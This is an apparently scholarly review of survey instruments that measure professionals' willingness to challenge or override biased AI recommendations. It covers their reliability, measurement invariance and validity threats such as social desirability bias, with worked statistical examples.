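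The ratings averaged about 68, but the average includes marketing, so it doesn't show how likely developers were to disclose or investigate bias. Tovmasyan and colleagues were studying whether people intend to act on their values, so a developer who values profit and plans a marketing campaign supports their hypothesis just as much as one who values fairness and pauses the software.

Endorsing a value correlated only weakly with intending the matching action (0.19). Participants also rated statements about workplace norms, such as "My company expects me to communicate transparently". The two norm items correlated slightly more strongly with intention (0.26 and 0.25), but each accounts for less than 7% of the variation in intentions. With the other predictors held constant, developers who rated their company's expectations ten points higher rated the matching action only about one point higher.

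Developers who felt more able to act on a value had slightly weaker intentions to do so, with correlations of −0.10 and −0.14 for the two items on perceived control. Ajzen's theory predicts the opposite. The article's abstract also reverses the relationship, with low control going together with weak intentions. Employment may partly explain the result, since participants who had no job at the time reported more control and weaker intentions than those who did. Perhaps it is easier to believe that one could produce fair technology when one has no employer's deadlines to meet.

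After each scenario, participants also chose the "most beneficial" of the three actions. The correlation between an action's likelihood rating and whether the participant chose it was only 0.09, which is very low even allowing for the crudeness of a choice among three options. This may reflect the difference between a "would" and a "should" question. "Beneficial" is also ambiguous, because an action can benefit patients and harm the company. Researchers could draw quite different conclusions about the same developers depending on which question they asked.

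The scenario covers reporting a problem to others and taking a system out of use. Both matter for bias, and a developer can do them on a larger scale than any recruiter or loan officer. But the developer isn't using an algorithm's recommendation to decide a case, and doesn't have to notice the problem because the customer already has.

### Students asked about confronting a supervisor

*Motivating Transparent Communications About Bias in Healthcare Technology Development* (Tovmasyan, Liefgreen and colleagues, 2025) includes a measure of "ethical voice". One item measures willingness to talk to a supervisor "who wanted to keep bias under wraps". Respondents rated each statement from −3 (highly disagree) to 3 (highly agree). Each respondent saw three statements drawn at random from six, so two people's scores could be based on different statements.

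The respondents were computer science students, 271 in one experiment and 209 in another. They watched a video of under five minutes that encouraged developers to be open about bias. Some videos supported the viewer's own choice and others applied pressure, and within each style some stressed profit and others the law. In the first experiment, the students didn't notice the intended differences between the videos. For the second, the researchers sharpened the accompanying instructions. Students in the pressure groups had to consider why a lack of transparency is "morally flawed and shameful". The second experiment also added a group that watched no video.

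Neither experiment found an effect on ethical voice. Differences in design may explain why these results differ from those of the programmers' study. The programmers read opposite claims about whether bias was their responsibility, while the students' videos all argued for transparency and differed only in style and incentive. The second experiment is more informative because it included a group that saw no video, and that group was not detectably less willing to speak up than the others. With only about 42 students per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

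The students' own motives were more closely related to their answers. In the second experiment, ethical voice correlated at 0.32 with internal motivation ("I value transparency") and at 0.23 with external motivation ("I wouldn't want people to think I'm not transparent"). The correlation with external motivation is a reason for caution, because students who want to appear transparent may say they would confront the supervisor even if they wouldn't.

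The researchers also asked whether students would take a course on designing transparent and fair AI systems. Students could answer "Yes, sign me up" or "No, thank you", but the question began "If a course were to be offered to me", so saying yes didn't commit them to any time. A real registration page would have been a simple way to test behaviour. Most students have also never had a supervisor who wanted to hide a biased product, so their answers are guesses about a job they don't yet have.

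### How sure a cardiologist wants to be

Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 UK consultant cardiologists about two kinds of disagreement with an AI tool over coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. When the cardiologist had diagnosed the disease and the tool contradicted the diagnosis, respondents said they would need to be 69% confident in their own diagnosis, on average, to disregard the tool. When the tool reported disease that the cardiologist had not found, the average was 65%.

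These figures are hard to interpret, partly because the article describes them both as the confidence needed to disregard the AI's advice and as the confidence needed to take no further action. The two differ because a cardiologist can reject the AI's conclusion and still order another scan to be safe. The scenarios also concerned AI tools in general, so respondents had to imagine how accurate the tool was. The right threshold depends on that accuracy, and 69% would be far too cautious with a tool that is usually wrong and perhaps too bold with one that almost never is.

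Cardiologists who trusted AI more wanted to be surer of themselves before disregarding it, in at least one of two situations. When the tool contradicted a diagnosis of disease, each additional point on a five-point scale of confidence in AI was associated with a threshold for disregarding the tool that was 7.7 percentage points higher. When the tool reported disease that the cardiologist had missed, the increase was 4.6 points, which was not statistically significant and could plausibly be due to chance. Mahdavi and colleagues say in their discussion that the link was particularly strong in the second situation, but their regression results show a larger increase in the first. Years of experience, the number of tests reviewed each month and current use of AI were not significantly associated with the threshold in either situation.

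The cardiologists also described in their own words what they would do next. They most often mentioned further investigations, followed by steps such as asking colleagues for a second opinion and reviewing the patient's tests and records. Only a few would have done nothing more. A questionnaire that offered only "follow the AI" and "override the AI" would have missed the most common answer. Cardiologists can often order another test before resolving a disagreement, while a recruiter with a deadline that afternoon has fewer ways to postpone the choice.

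When asked about the risks of following the AI, respondents mentioned wrong diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and their own legal liability. The scenarios involved a possible error but not worse treatment of any group of patients, so the thresholds can't be carried over to biased recommendations. The same article analyses a clinical trial in which an AI system and cardiologists disagreed about 113 of 854 patients. It doesn't link these cases to the survey answers, so the cases aren't evidence of whether the respondents apply the thresholds they reported.

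### Scenarios in which the algorithm is right

Other surveys of doctors cover accepting AI but not resisting it. *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice* (Goh, Chia and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 165 gastroenterologists and surgeons in the Asia-Pacific region, two thirds of whom had already used AI at work. Participants imagined an informal meeting at which colleagues described what an algorithm can do with polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. One colleague said the algorithm had detected a polyp, which a biopsy confirmed. Another said it could also tell different kinds of polyp apart, and a third said it could guide a biopsy needle more precisely than a human.

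For each use, participants answered one question about risk, one about acceptance and one about trust, all on seven-point scales:

| Measure | Question | Detecting polyps | Classifying polyps | Guiding the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "I expect major risks involved with the artificial intelligence diagnosis" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Acceptance | Can the algorithm sometimes do this better than humans? | 6 | 6 | 5 |
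| Trust | "I am ready to try the method myself" | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The figures are medians, so at least half of the doctors gave that answer or a higher one. Doctors were more willing to let an algorithm look for polyps than guide an instrument inside a patient, although they did not expect the intervention to be riskier. Goh and colleagues conclude that the relationship among risk, acceptance and trust isn't straightforward. This may be partly because the risk question refers to a diagnosis even when the scenario is about an intervention.

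The survey doesn't measure willingness to override, because the algorithm succeeds or performs well in every scenario and participants have nothing to object to. A doctor who is ready to try the method might also be quick to reject a bad result from it, while one who refuses to try it will never have a result to reject. The acceptance question is about an algorithm's ability and the trust question is about trying it out, so the names of such measures are a poor guide to their content. The colleague in the detection scenario ordered a biopsy before relying on the algorithm, but the survey has no question about whether participants would have done the same.

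### A general scale of critical thinking about AI

The most thoroughly tested instrument in this group isn't aimed at professionals. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a scale for users of systems that generate text and other content, such as chatbots. They started with 90 items and reduced them to 13 through expert review, sorting exercises and statistical analysis. Six studies with 1,341 participants went into developing and testing it. Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the items form three groups:

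- *Verification*, with items such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable"
- *Motivation to understand AI*, with items such as "I try to understand why the AI makes certain recommendations"
- *Reflection on responsible AI*, with items about ethics, the environment and who gets hurt by what AI produces

Verification helps a recruiter notice a problem, and motivation comes close to asking for reasons, but no item covers rejecting an output, reporting it or making a different decision. The researchers also dropped the item closest to bias detection, "I often wonder if AI responses are biased in any way", because it didn't fit the group of items they had written it for. That was a reasonable statistical decision for a general scale, but a study of biased recommendations would need an item like it.

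Lau and colleagues checked whether the wish to make a good impression, a common problem with self-report, was related to scores on their scale. Scores were unrelated to a standard measure of this tendency (r = 0.01). This is encouraging, although the participants were anonymous and no employer saw their answers.

Unlike the studies above, this study also included a task. In a chat window, 191 adults marked 12 statements, half of them true, as correct, incorrect or unsure. The source link for each statement led to a relevant page, led to an irrelevant page, failed to load or was missing. People who scored one point higher on the scale got about 7 percentage points more answers right, which is less than one extra statement out of 12. Scores on the scale accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy.

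The relationship was strongest for statements without a useful source. Lau and colleagues infer that critical thinkers looked for evidence elsewhere. Participants' own reports give this some support, since high scorers said they had verified more statements and used more methods, but the study didn't track what people looked up. "Unsure" also counted as a wrong answer, so someone who guessed every time would get about half of the statements right, while someone who always admitted uncertainty would get none. High scorers may have checked more, known more or been more willing to commit to an answer.

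The task shows that answers to a questionnaire about AI can weakly predict performance. But it tested how people judge facts, and nobody had to overrule a system, explain the decision to a manager or face consequences for being wrong.

### The instruments side by side

The studies that ask about bias mostly involve people who build AI systems or are training to, and who have no recommendation to override. The doctors do face recommendations, but their questionnaires don't ask about bias. A questionnaire for recruiters or loan officers would have to cover both bias and the decision to override a recommendation.

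| Instrument | Population | What it measures | Was behaviour also observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to correct bias, by Román Almánzar and colleagues | 263 US programmers | Speaking up and taking unspecified corrective action | No |
| Workplace scenarios, by Tovmasyan and colleagues | 185 healthcare AI developers | Warning customers, pausing and investigating the software, or marketing it | No |
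| Ethical voice, by Tovmasyan and colleagues | 271 and 209 computer science students | Speaking up about hidden bias, for example to a supervisor | No, the course sign-up was hypothetical |
| Required confidence, by Mahdavi and colleagues | 61 UK cardiologists | Confidence needed to disregard AI, and next steps | Not for the survey respondents |
| Colonoscopy scenarios, by Goh and colleagues | 165 Asia-Pacific gastroenterologists and surgeons | Expected risk, belief in the algorithm's ability and readiness to try it | No |
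| Critical thinking in AI use, by Lau and colleagues | Adults in general, 191 of them in the task | Checking AI output, trying to understand AI and reflecting on its effects | Yes for accuracy in judging statements, but checking was self-reported |

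## How consistent are the scores?

A loan officer who gets an override score of 3.5 today might get 4.5 next month, or with a different set of scenarios. Reliability is how consistent a score stays when researchers repeat the measurement with other items, with other scenarios or on another occasion. A questionnaire can be reliable across one of these changes but not another. Studies usually report Cronbach's alpha, which covers only consistency across items.

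### Agreement among items

Alpha estimates how well a score would agree with the score from another set of similar items. For standardised items, which researchers have rescaled to have the same spread, the formula is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Alpha rises when the items correlate more strongly. It also rises when there are more items, because chance fluctuations in the answers partly cancel out. Nine items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 2.7 / 3.4, or 0.79.

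The nine items on programmers' intention to correct bias had an alpha of 0.98. Solving the formula for r gives roughly the average correlation behind that figure:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α) = 0.98 / (9 − 8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.85

Three items that correlate this strongly would have an alpha of about 0.94, so the other six add only about 0.04. If the items correlated at 0.3, it would take about 115 of them to reach 0.98.

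Such a high correlation suggests that the items nearly repeat one another. Speaking up for minorities and taking corrective action are different acts, but few participants seem to have distinguished between them. They may have answered all nine items according to whether they favour correcting bias in general. Some may also have ticked the same number for every item. A questionnaire that covered a wider range of acts, including unpopular ones and ones that require personal sacrifice, would probably have a lower alpha and provide more information.

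Román Almánzar and colleagues also report McDonald's omega, a similar measure that allows some items to reflect the trait more strongly than others. It was 0.98 too.

Alpha can also be converted into a margin of error for one person's score, the standard error of measurement. The programmers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.84, so:

standard error = SD × √(1 − α) = 1.84 × √0.02 ≈ 0.26

For a programmer who scored 5.0, a 95% range would run from about 4.5 to 5.5. This range covers only the error from using these nine items instead of nine others like them. It doesn't account for changes in mood from week to week, or for the difference between responding to a general statement and responding to a particular biased system.

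Alpha also depends on who answers. The programmers' scores were spread widely over a 1-to-7 scale. If recruiters answered with the same standard error of 0.26 but a standard deviation of only 0.8, alpha would fall to 1 − 0.26² / 0.8², or about 0.89, although the items were just as precise. In *Developing a Situational Judgement Test to Assess Clinical Judgement*, a pilot study with fourth-year medical students, alpha ranged from 0.19 to 0.84 across cohorts. Researchers who borrow a scale therefore need to recalculate alpha for their own respondents.

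### Agreement across scenarios

The four items for loan officers in the earlier example all concerned the same loan. An officer who considers postcodes a fair basis for lending would give low answers to all four, so the answers would be consistent because the items share a scenario. The same officer might be outraged by the version about nationality. Alpha for the postcode items would therefore reflect the officer's view of postcodes as well as any general willingness to override.

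An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that override scores on a single scenario have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.00. Of this, 0.40 comes from differences between officers that appear in every scenario. The remaining 0.60 comes from person-by-scenario differences, meaning that some officers react unusually strongly or weakly to this particular case, and from random error. If researchers average each officer's scores over n scenarios, the 0.60 shrinks and the 0.40 doesn't:

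reliability = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 / n)

| Number of scenarios | Reliability | Standard error of an officer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

This is the formula for alpha with scenarios in place of items and an average correlation of 0.40.

Suppose that 0.58 of the 0.60 comes from officers' reactions to the particular scenario and only 0.02 from random error. Researchers who used one scenario would find an alpha of 0.40 + 0.58 = 0.98, the same as in the programmers' study, but scores from two different scenarios would correlate at only 0.40. Writing more items about the same loan could reduce only the 0.02. If officers have time for ten answers, two questions about each of five scenarios would be much better than ten questions about one.

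Low reliability matters most when an employer uses the scores to judge individuals. With hundreds of respondents, much of the error cancels out in group averages. But a study with only one scenario still can't show whether its result would hold for another scenario.

### What situational judgement tests suggest

The closest evidence on how well scores from different scenarios agree comes from the situational judgement tests used to select job applicants. Jackson and LoPilato (2016), in *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects*, analysed three of them, taken by 2,320 applicants for customer service jobs, 989 for graduate jobs in a government department and 7,934 for jobs in local government. Each test had 20 situations, and applicants rated the effectiveness of four possible responses to each.

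Reliability ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 for the overall score but was too low to be useful for single situations. The average correlation between situations was between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on the test. For a test with 20 situations, these correlations predict a reliability between 0.51 and 0.77, close to the reported range. Even with a correlation of 0.14, a test with ten situations would have a reliability of only 0.62.

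The 0.40 in the invented example may therefore be too high. But selection tests usually cover several skills, while an override questionnaire presents variations on one dilemma, so answers to its scenarios might be more consistent. Researchers could check this by giving a pilot group several scenarios.

Jackson and LoPilato found that applicants' general level accounted for 48% to 67% of the variance in overall scores, and their particular reactions to situations for only 1.9% to 2.6%. The overall scores average over 20 situations, which divides the situation-specific part by about 20, so its small share doesn't show that scenarios are interchangeable. Multiplying by 20 to undo this gives about 38 for reactions to a single situation in the customer service test, compared with 67 for the general level, and about 51 compared with 63 in the graduate test. These rough estimates suggest that with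 a single scenario, a person's reaction to that case can account for more than half as much variance as their general tendency.

Estimates of consistency also depend on the statistical method. *Estimating Trait and Situational Variance in a Situational Judgment Test* (Friede Westring, Oswald and colleagues, 2009) examined a test for use in education. Situations accounted for about 43% of the variance on average, and the traits the test was designed to measure accounted for about 13%. When Jackson and LoPilato re-analysed the data, the effect of situations alone almost disappeared. Much of the variance came instead from combinations of person, trait and situation, which some researchers also count as a situational effect. The disagreement is partly about what to call a situational effect, and in both analyses people's answers depended on the situation presented.

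*A Meta-Analytical Multilevel Reliability Generalization of Situational Judgment Tests (SJTs)* (2016) combined alpha values from many studies and concluded that reliability is typically rather low and below the levels recommended for high-stakes uses. Campion, Ployhart and MacKenzie's 2014 review found an average alpha of 0.57 across 129 samples.

Low alphas partly result from design, because items that test different skills don't correlate strongly. For *Assessing professionalism in mental health clinicians*, researchers chose the final items mainly for how well they predicted outside measures and deliberately disregarded internal consistency. That is reasonable for a selection test, which can be useful without measuring any single trait, but it would be hard to defend for a questionnaire that reports one score as "willingness to override".

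### Asking again on another day

To measure retest reliability, researchers give the same people the same questionnaire twice and correlate the scores. After a few days people may remember their answers, and after a year they may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a discrimination case at their own bank. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a general shift in scores, because the correlation would be the same if everyone scored one point higher the second time.

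Campion and colleagues found only eight samples with retest figures for situational judgement tests, which averaged 0.61. Suppose an override questionnaire had the same retest reliability and its scores had a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of one score would be √0.39, or 0.62. The difference between two scores contains the error of both, so its standard error would be 0.62 × √2, or 0.88. An officer's score would have to change by about 1.7 points before the bank could be reasonably confident, at the usual 95% level, that the change was not due to chance alone. The average of 200 officers would be much more stable, so the questionnaire could still help the bank evaluate a training course.

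New scenarios for the second round would prevent officers from repeating remembered answers, but they might not be equivalent to the old ones. Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Situational judgment tests in high-stakes settings*, compared three ways of writing a second version of a test, using data from 3,361 people. Even small changes to the situations' context significantly lowered the agreement between versions, while tighter rules for writing the second version raised it. A bank could also give half of its officers version A before the training and version B afterwards, and reverse the order for the other half, so that a difference in difficulty between the versions would not look like an effect of the training.

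### One trait or several

Alpha can be high even when the items measure different things, although it is often taken as evidence that they all measure the same thing. Suppose a questionnaire for loan officers has four items about challenging a recommendation and four about overriding it, and that items of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and items of different kinds at only 0.2. The average correlation among all eight is 0.37, which gives a respectable alpha of 0.83. But officers' average scores for challenging and overriding would correlate at only 0.29.

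Factor analysis can reveal this pattern by identifying a small number of underlying traits, called factors, that could account for the correlations among the items. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the item reflects that factor. In an exploratory analysis, researchers derive the groups of items from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify the groups in advance, here challenging and overriding, and test how well that model reproduces the correlations. With the invented figures, two factors would fit much better than one.

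When a questionnaire has several scenarios, its items may group by scenario rather than by act. An exploratory analysis could then produce a "postcode loan" factor and a "nationality loan" factor. Jackson and LoPilato argue that exploratory analysis isn't suited to items that share a situation, and that this may be why researchers have seldom found interpretable factors in situational judgement tests. A confirmatory model can include both kinds of grouping. Friede Westring and colleagues used one with separate factors for traits and situations, and a model of the loan questionnaire could have separate factors for acts and scenarios.

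### Comparing nurses with recruiters

A hospital nurse and a recruiter may be equally willing to challenge an algorithm and still give different answers. Suppose the hospital has a simple form for reporting software problems and the recruitment firm has none. For that reason alone, nurses might score 1.5 points higher than recruiters on "I would report this recommendation". If the questionnaire has four items and the groups answer the other three alike, the nurses' average will be almost 0.4 points higher. A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference in willingness.

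Measurement invariance means that the items work alike in both groups. A simple model of one person's answer to an item is:

answer = intercept + loading × willingness + error

The intercept is the expected answer at a fixed starting level of willingness. The loading is how much the answer rises when willingness rises by one point. Researchers usually check three conditions in order:

- The items form the same factors in both professions. If reporting is part of overriding for nurses but a separate matter for recruiters, the total scores have different meanings.
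- The loadings are equal. Otherwise a one-point difference in willingness changes the scores more in one profession than in the other, and relationships with other measures, such as experience, are not comparable.
- The intercepts are equal. The reporting form violates this condition, because nurses answer higher at the same level of willingness. Comparisons of averages depend on it.

If only one or two items fail, researchers can allow those items to differ and base the comparison on the rest.

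Translation can cause the same problems. The German verb *anfechten* is a correct translation of "contest", but it suggests a formal legal challenge, so German respondents might agree with the item less often. People in different countries may also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. A second translator can catch errors of meaning by translating the German version back into English, but checking whether the items work the same way in both groups requires data from both.

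Even a small change of setting can affect consistency. In *Work-Contextualized Situational Judgment Tests*, Mena Serrano, Walton and colleagues (2026) gave American high-school students almost identical scenarios set at school and at work. In one scenario, for example, students had to revise either an English essay or a report for their boss. They rated how likely they were to take each of several actions. Alpha fell from 0.68 in the school setting to 0.57 in the work setting for conscientiousness, and from 0.75 to 0.58 for integrity, but did not change significantly for the other four traits. These results aren't a test of invariance, and the respondents were teenagers, with no work experience among about a quarter of one sample and a third of the other. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a scenario written for recruiters will work equally well for nurses if "applicant" is changed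 to "patient".

Comparing the two professions poses a more basic problem, because realistic scenarios for a nurse differ from those for a recruiter. If the two groups share no scenarios, nobody can tell whether a lower average reflects less willingness or harder scenarios. Some scenarios therefore need to suit both, such as one in which a team leader uses software that gives most of the weekend shifts to recent immigrants. For the profession-specific scenarios, experts would have to judge whether the bias is equally clear and whether overriding has equally serious downsides. The study also needs a large sample from each profession, usually at least a few hundred people. The validation study for the test of mental health clinicians' professionalism included 73 nurses and 36 other health professionals, too few for a convincing test of invariance between the two groups.

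### Checks on the existing instruments

For the programmers' scale, Román Almánzar and colleagues report alpha and omega but no factor analysis, retest or test of invariance. A factor analysis would be especially useful because they also used similar items to measure how responsible participants felt for bias. Each additional point of responsibility was associated with a 0.79-point higher score for intention to correct bias. Analysing both sets of items together would show whether participants distinguished feeling responsible from intending to act.

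Measurement invariance matters for the comparison of participants who are more and less accepting of social hierarchy. Someone who dislikes the phrase "marginalized groups" may reject an item that contains it but still be willing to fix a model that misjudges women. Such reactions to wording could partly explain the difference in average intention between the two halves of the sample. They are less likely to distort the effect of the texts within each half, because the people compared there hold similar views and answered the same items.

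Goh and colleagues went further in their survey of gastroenterologists, using a confirmatory factor analysis to check that their new scenario questions measured a single trait. They assessed reliability with omega hierarchical, which estimates the share of score variance that comes from one general factor. If they analysed the three questions from each scenario (on risk, acceptance and trust) separately, the factor analysis could not have shown poor overall fit, because a one-factor model with three items has enough free values to reproduce any correlations it allows. Testing fit would require at least four items or additional restrictions on the model.

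The respondents came from twelve countries and areas, including 50 from mainland China, 33 from Taiwan and one each from New Zealand and the Philippines. These groups are too small for a serious test of whether the questions work the same way across countries. The survey was in English, so it needed no translation, but doctors with different levels of English may have read the questions differently.

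The cardiologists stated how confident they would need to be to disregard an AI tool, but each threshold was the answer to a single question, so alpha can't be calculated. Researchers would have to ask the same cardiologists again to learn whether someone who answered 70% would repeat that figure or say 85%.

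## Do the scores measure willingness to correct bias, or something else?

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what researchers say it measures. A questionnaire can look reliable without being valid. For example, a loan officer who always picks the most flattering answer will get much the same score every time, but that score doesn't measure willingness to correct bias. A high score alone doesn't show that willingness, because the officer may want to look good, may be reacting to a text that points out the bias, may be following cues in the wording, or may distrust every algorithm.

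### The admirable answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that other people, or the respondents themselves, will approve of. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared people's answers with records of what they had done. In Uganda, 85% of firms that had evaded tax denied it. In a Norwegian survey, more people overstated their voting by phone (4.2%) than online (2.8%), which suggests that people are less candid when someone is listening. Loan officers' answers about a hypothetical loan can't be checked against any record, so they can exaggerate more easily, but they also have less to hide than tax evaders.

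Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives for such answers: fear of material consequences, fear of other people's judgement, and the wish to think well of oneself. Which answer looks admirable also depends on who is asking. An officer who fills in a university's survey about fairness will probably guess that overriding is the right answer. At a bank that rewards speed and discourages overrides, the same officer may understate their willingness to override, and the score will be too low.

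Randall and Fernandes (2013), in *The Social Desirability Response Bias in Ethics Research* (first published in 1991), asked 348 management students whether they had done ten unethical things, such as plagiarising a term paper. The students also completed a scale of impression management, the deliberate effort to look good, with items such as "I have never dropped litter on the street". Students who scored higher on this scale reported more ethical conduct (r = 0.53), even though the survey was anonymous and they put their answers and identification sheets in separate boxes. Self-deception, meaning sincere but over-positive beliefs about oneself, correlated only weakly with reported conduct (r = 0.10).

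The correlation of 0.53 doesn't prove that anyone lied, because a student who really never drops litter may also never plagiarise. To test this, Randall and Fernandes asked how familiar students were with ten films, products and other items that did not exist. Students who claimed to know them scored slightly higher on impression management (0.11), but they did not report more ethical conduct (−0.07, which could be chance). Randall and Fernandes conclude that most of the pattern probably reflects real differences in conduct and some reflects the bias. They also suggest that their results show a minimum level of bias, because they took more precautions than most researchers. That doesn't follow, because an unknown part of the correlation comes from honest answers.

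The choice of social desirability scale matters too. The older, widely used Marlowe-Crowne scale correlated at only 0.24 with the same students' reported conduct. Lau and colleagues found that their scale of critical thinking about AI was unrelated to socially desirable responding, but how reassuring that is depends on how good their measure of such responding was.

Social desirability bias can also create differences between groups. In *Associations between Hofstede's cultural constructs and social desirability response bias*, Bernardi (2006) found that women scored higher than men on an image management scale overall and in seven of twelve country comparisons. He warns that this casts doubt on earlier findings that women are more ethically sensitive. If a bank's female loan officers scored higher than its male loan officers on willingness to override, that difference could also reflect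 image management.

### Anonymous and indirect questions

Anonymity is the simplest remedy. It reduces the fear of consequences and of other people's judgement, but it can't stop officers from flattering themselves. Respondents also have to believe the promise of anonymity, and Bursztyn and colleagues warn that stressing this promise can signal that a question is sensitive.

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total. Suppose half of a group of recruiters see three harmless statements and report how many are true of them, while the other half see the same three plus "I have sent on a ranking that I considered unfair". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of recruiters have sent on such a ranking. The method needs large samples and can't score an individual recruiter. It can also confuse people. In the Ugandan tax study, the proportion of admissions that were false rose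 from 5% with direct questions to about 18% with a list.

Third-person questions, such as "Would most officers at your bank approve this loan?", ask what others would do, in the hope that people will attribute their own inclinations to their colleagues. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The researchers attribute the gap to social desirability, and students in a second survey mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. But students may also have overestimated how much their peers use AI, as the American public broadcaster KQED points out. A loan officer with a low opinion of colleagues would likewise give a low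 estimate for them, regardless of what he or she would do.

Bernardi and Nash (2023), in *The importance and efficacy of controlling for social desirability response bias*, tested such remedies with 365 business students. Self-administered questionnaires and indirect questions were not enough, because a direct measure of social desirability bias still predicted the answers. Leaving that measure out also changed which other variables were statistically significant. They argue that surveys should include one, but fewer than 5% of survey studies on accounting and ethics do. This is sensible, but researchers should report results with and without adjusting for the bias. Adjusting for impression management may remove real differences, because conscientious people can honestly score high on both the impression management scale and the willingness questionnaire.

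### Bias that the text has already pointed out

Bursztyn and colleagues list scenarios among the remedies for social desirability bias, although they describe the evidence as limited. Scenarios can vary several features of a situation at once, so respondents may pay less attention to the sensitive one. A questionnaire loses this advantage if its text identifies the problem.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) used business cases of this kind in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*. In the hiring case, reproduced in the online appendix, respondents imagine they are executives at a technology company deciding whether to adopt software that scores job applications. Before answering, they read that critics fear the algorithm "may propagate biases in the historical data" and that 71% of the people it recommends for technical jobs are men.

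In the lending case, respondents read the same warning and also learn that the software charges Latinx and African-American borrowers about 3.2 basis points (0.032 percentage points) more interest than white borrowers, or about $32 a year on a $100,000 loan. Few people would spot such a gap in a table of loans, and some who read about it in the case may object without realising how small it is.

If a scenario points out the bias, the answers show how people react to a bias they know about. That is worth measuring if an analyst or a compliance team looks for bias and the loan officer only has to act on their warning. If the officer has to find the bias alone, the questionnaire score will be too high, since people often fail to notice bias that nobody points out. Suppose 30% of officers would notice that a postcode lowered an applicant's score, and 80% of those would override the recommendation.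 Only 24% of officers would then correct the bias, but a questionnaire that pointed it out could give a score of 80%, if the other officers would override just as often once told.

Researchers can separate noticing a bias from correcting it by first showing officers the application and the recommendation without comment. They would ask for a decision and a written explanation of anything that seems wrong, then reveal the analysts' finding about postcodes and ask for a decision again. The first decision must come before the reveal because officers can't un-notice the bias once they have read about it. The consent form and survey title must not mention fairness either. The drawback is that an officer who initially accepts the recommendation may have missed the postcode or may have considered it and found it legitimate, though the written explanations help to tell these apart.

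### Wording that moves the answers

Cowgill and colleagues wanted to know whether arguments about AI ethics change business decisions. They recruited about 500 people through Prolific for each of two experiments. In their abstract, they call the participants business decision-makers, but only 49% in one experiment and 40% in the other said they made, or might make, decisions like those in the cases.

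In the first experiment, participants judged one case without any commentary. Before the second case, some read an opinion piece arguing that algorithmic bias is inescapable, some read one urging them to compare the software with the existing process, and others read neither. They then rated how strongly they would recommend the software. These are the effects that Cowgill and colleagues report, all on the same measure:

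| What changed | Effect on the recommendation to adopt the software |
|---|---|
| Reading that bias is inescapable | −0.28 |
| Reading that the existing process is the right comparison | +0.19 |
| Supposing that the team spends six months on fairness problems | +0.27 |

The estimate of 0.19 is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the difference between the two opinion pieces (0.47) is very unlikely to be due to chance. One opinion piece thus lowered support for the software about as much as the prospect of six months' work on its fairness raised it.

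Information about the existing process had a larger effect than either piece. Participants who saw it recommended the software more strongly, by 0.65, than those who didn't. A list that is 71% men looks much less bad next to a process that chooses even more men. Leaving out how people decided before the software arrived therefore also influences the answers.

In the second experiment, an invented expert called Taylor assessed the software. Recommendation ratings were 1.1 higher when Taylor argued for the software than when Taylor argued against it. These ratings did not detectably differ by whether Taylor had a doctorate in physics and a scientific style or a doctorate in sociology and a plainer style.

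These participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, not whether to override one recommendation, and an opinion piece is a stronger intervention than a change in wording. The effects may therefore differ in size in a loan questionnaire. But many questionnaires open with a persuasive passage, as the programmers' study did with its text on who is responsible for fairness.

Such a passage can change what people believe or only what they think they ought to say. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend contacting participants again for a survey that appears to be unrelated. If the effect persists in that survey, pressure to please the researchers is a less likely explanation, although some participants will drop out and others may see the connection. An easier precaution is to randomly assign participants to one of two wordings and report the difference in their answers. If "the software disadvantages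 immigrants" produces much higher willingness than "the software gives immigrants lower scores", readers can see how much the result depends on the wording.

### Distrust of every recommendation

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of case apart, can separate sensitivity to bias from a general dislike of algorithms. It needs two rates:

- H, the share of biased recommendations that a person overrides
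- F, the share of sound recommendations that the same person overrides

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the person an impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of sound recommendations follow one bell curve, and impressions of biased ones follow another of the same width. The person overrides whenever the impression passes some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime (d′):

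d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A second number, c, describes the threshold:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A negative c means that the person overrides readily, and a positive c means that the person is reluctant to override. Here are three invented officers:

| Officer | Overrides of biased recommendations | Overrides of sound recommendations | d′ | c |
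|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Clara | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

If every recommendation in the questionnaire were biased, Anna and Ben would score the same, and both would score higher than Clara. But Anna can't tell biased recommendations from sound ones, while Clara can do so almost as well as Ben and is just more cautious. A questionnaire about correcting bias therefore also needs scenarios with sound recommendations.

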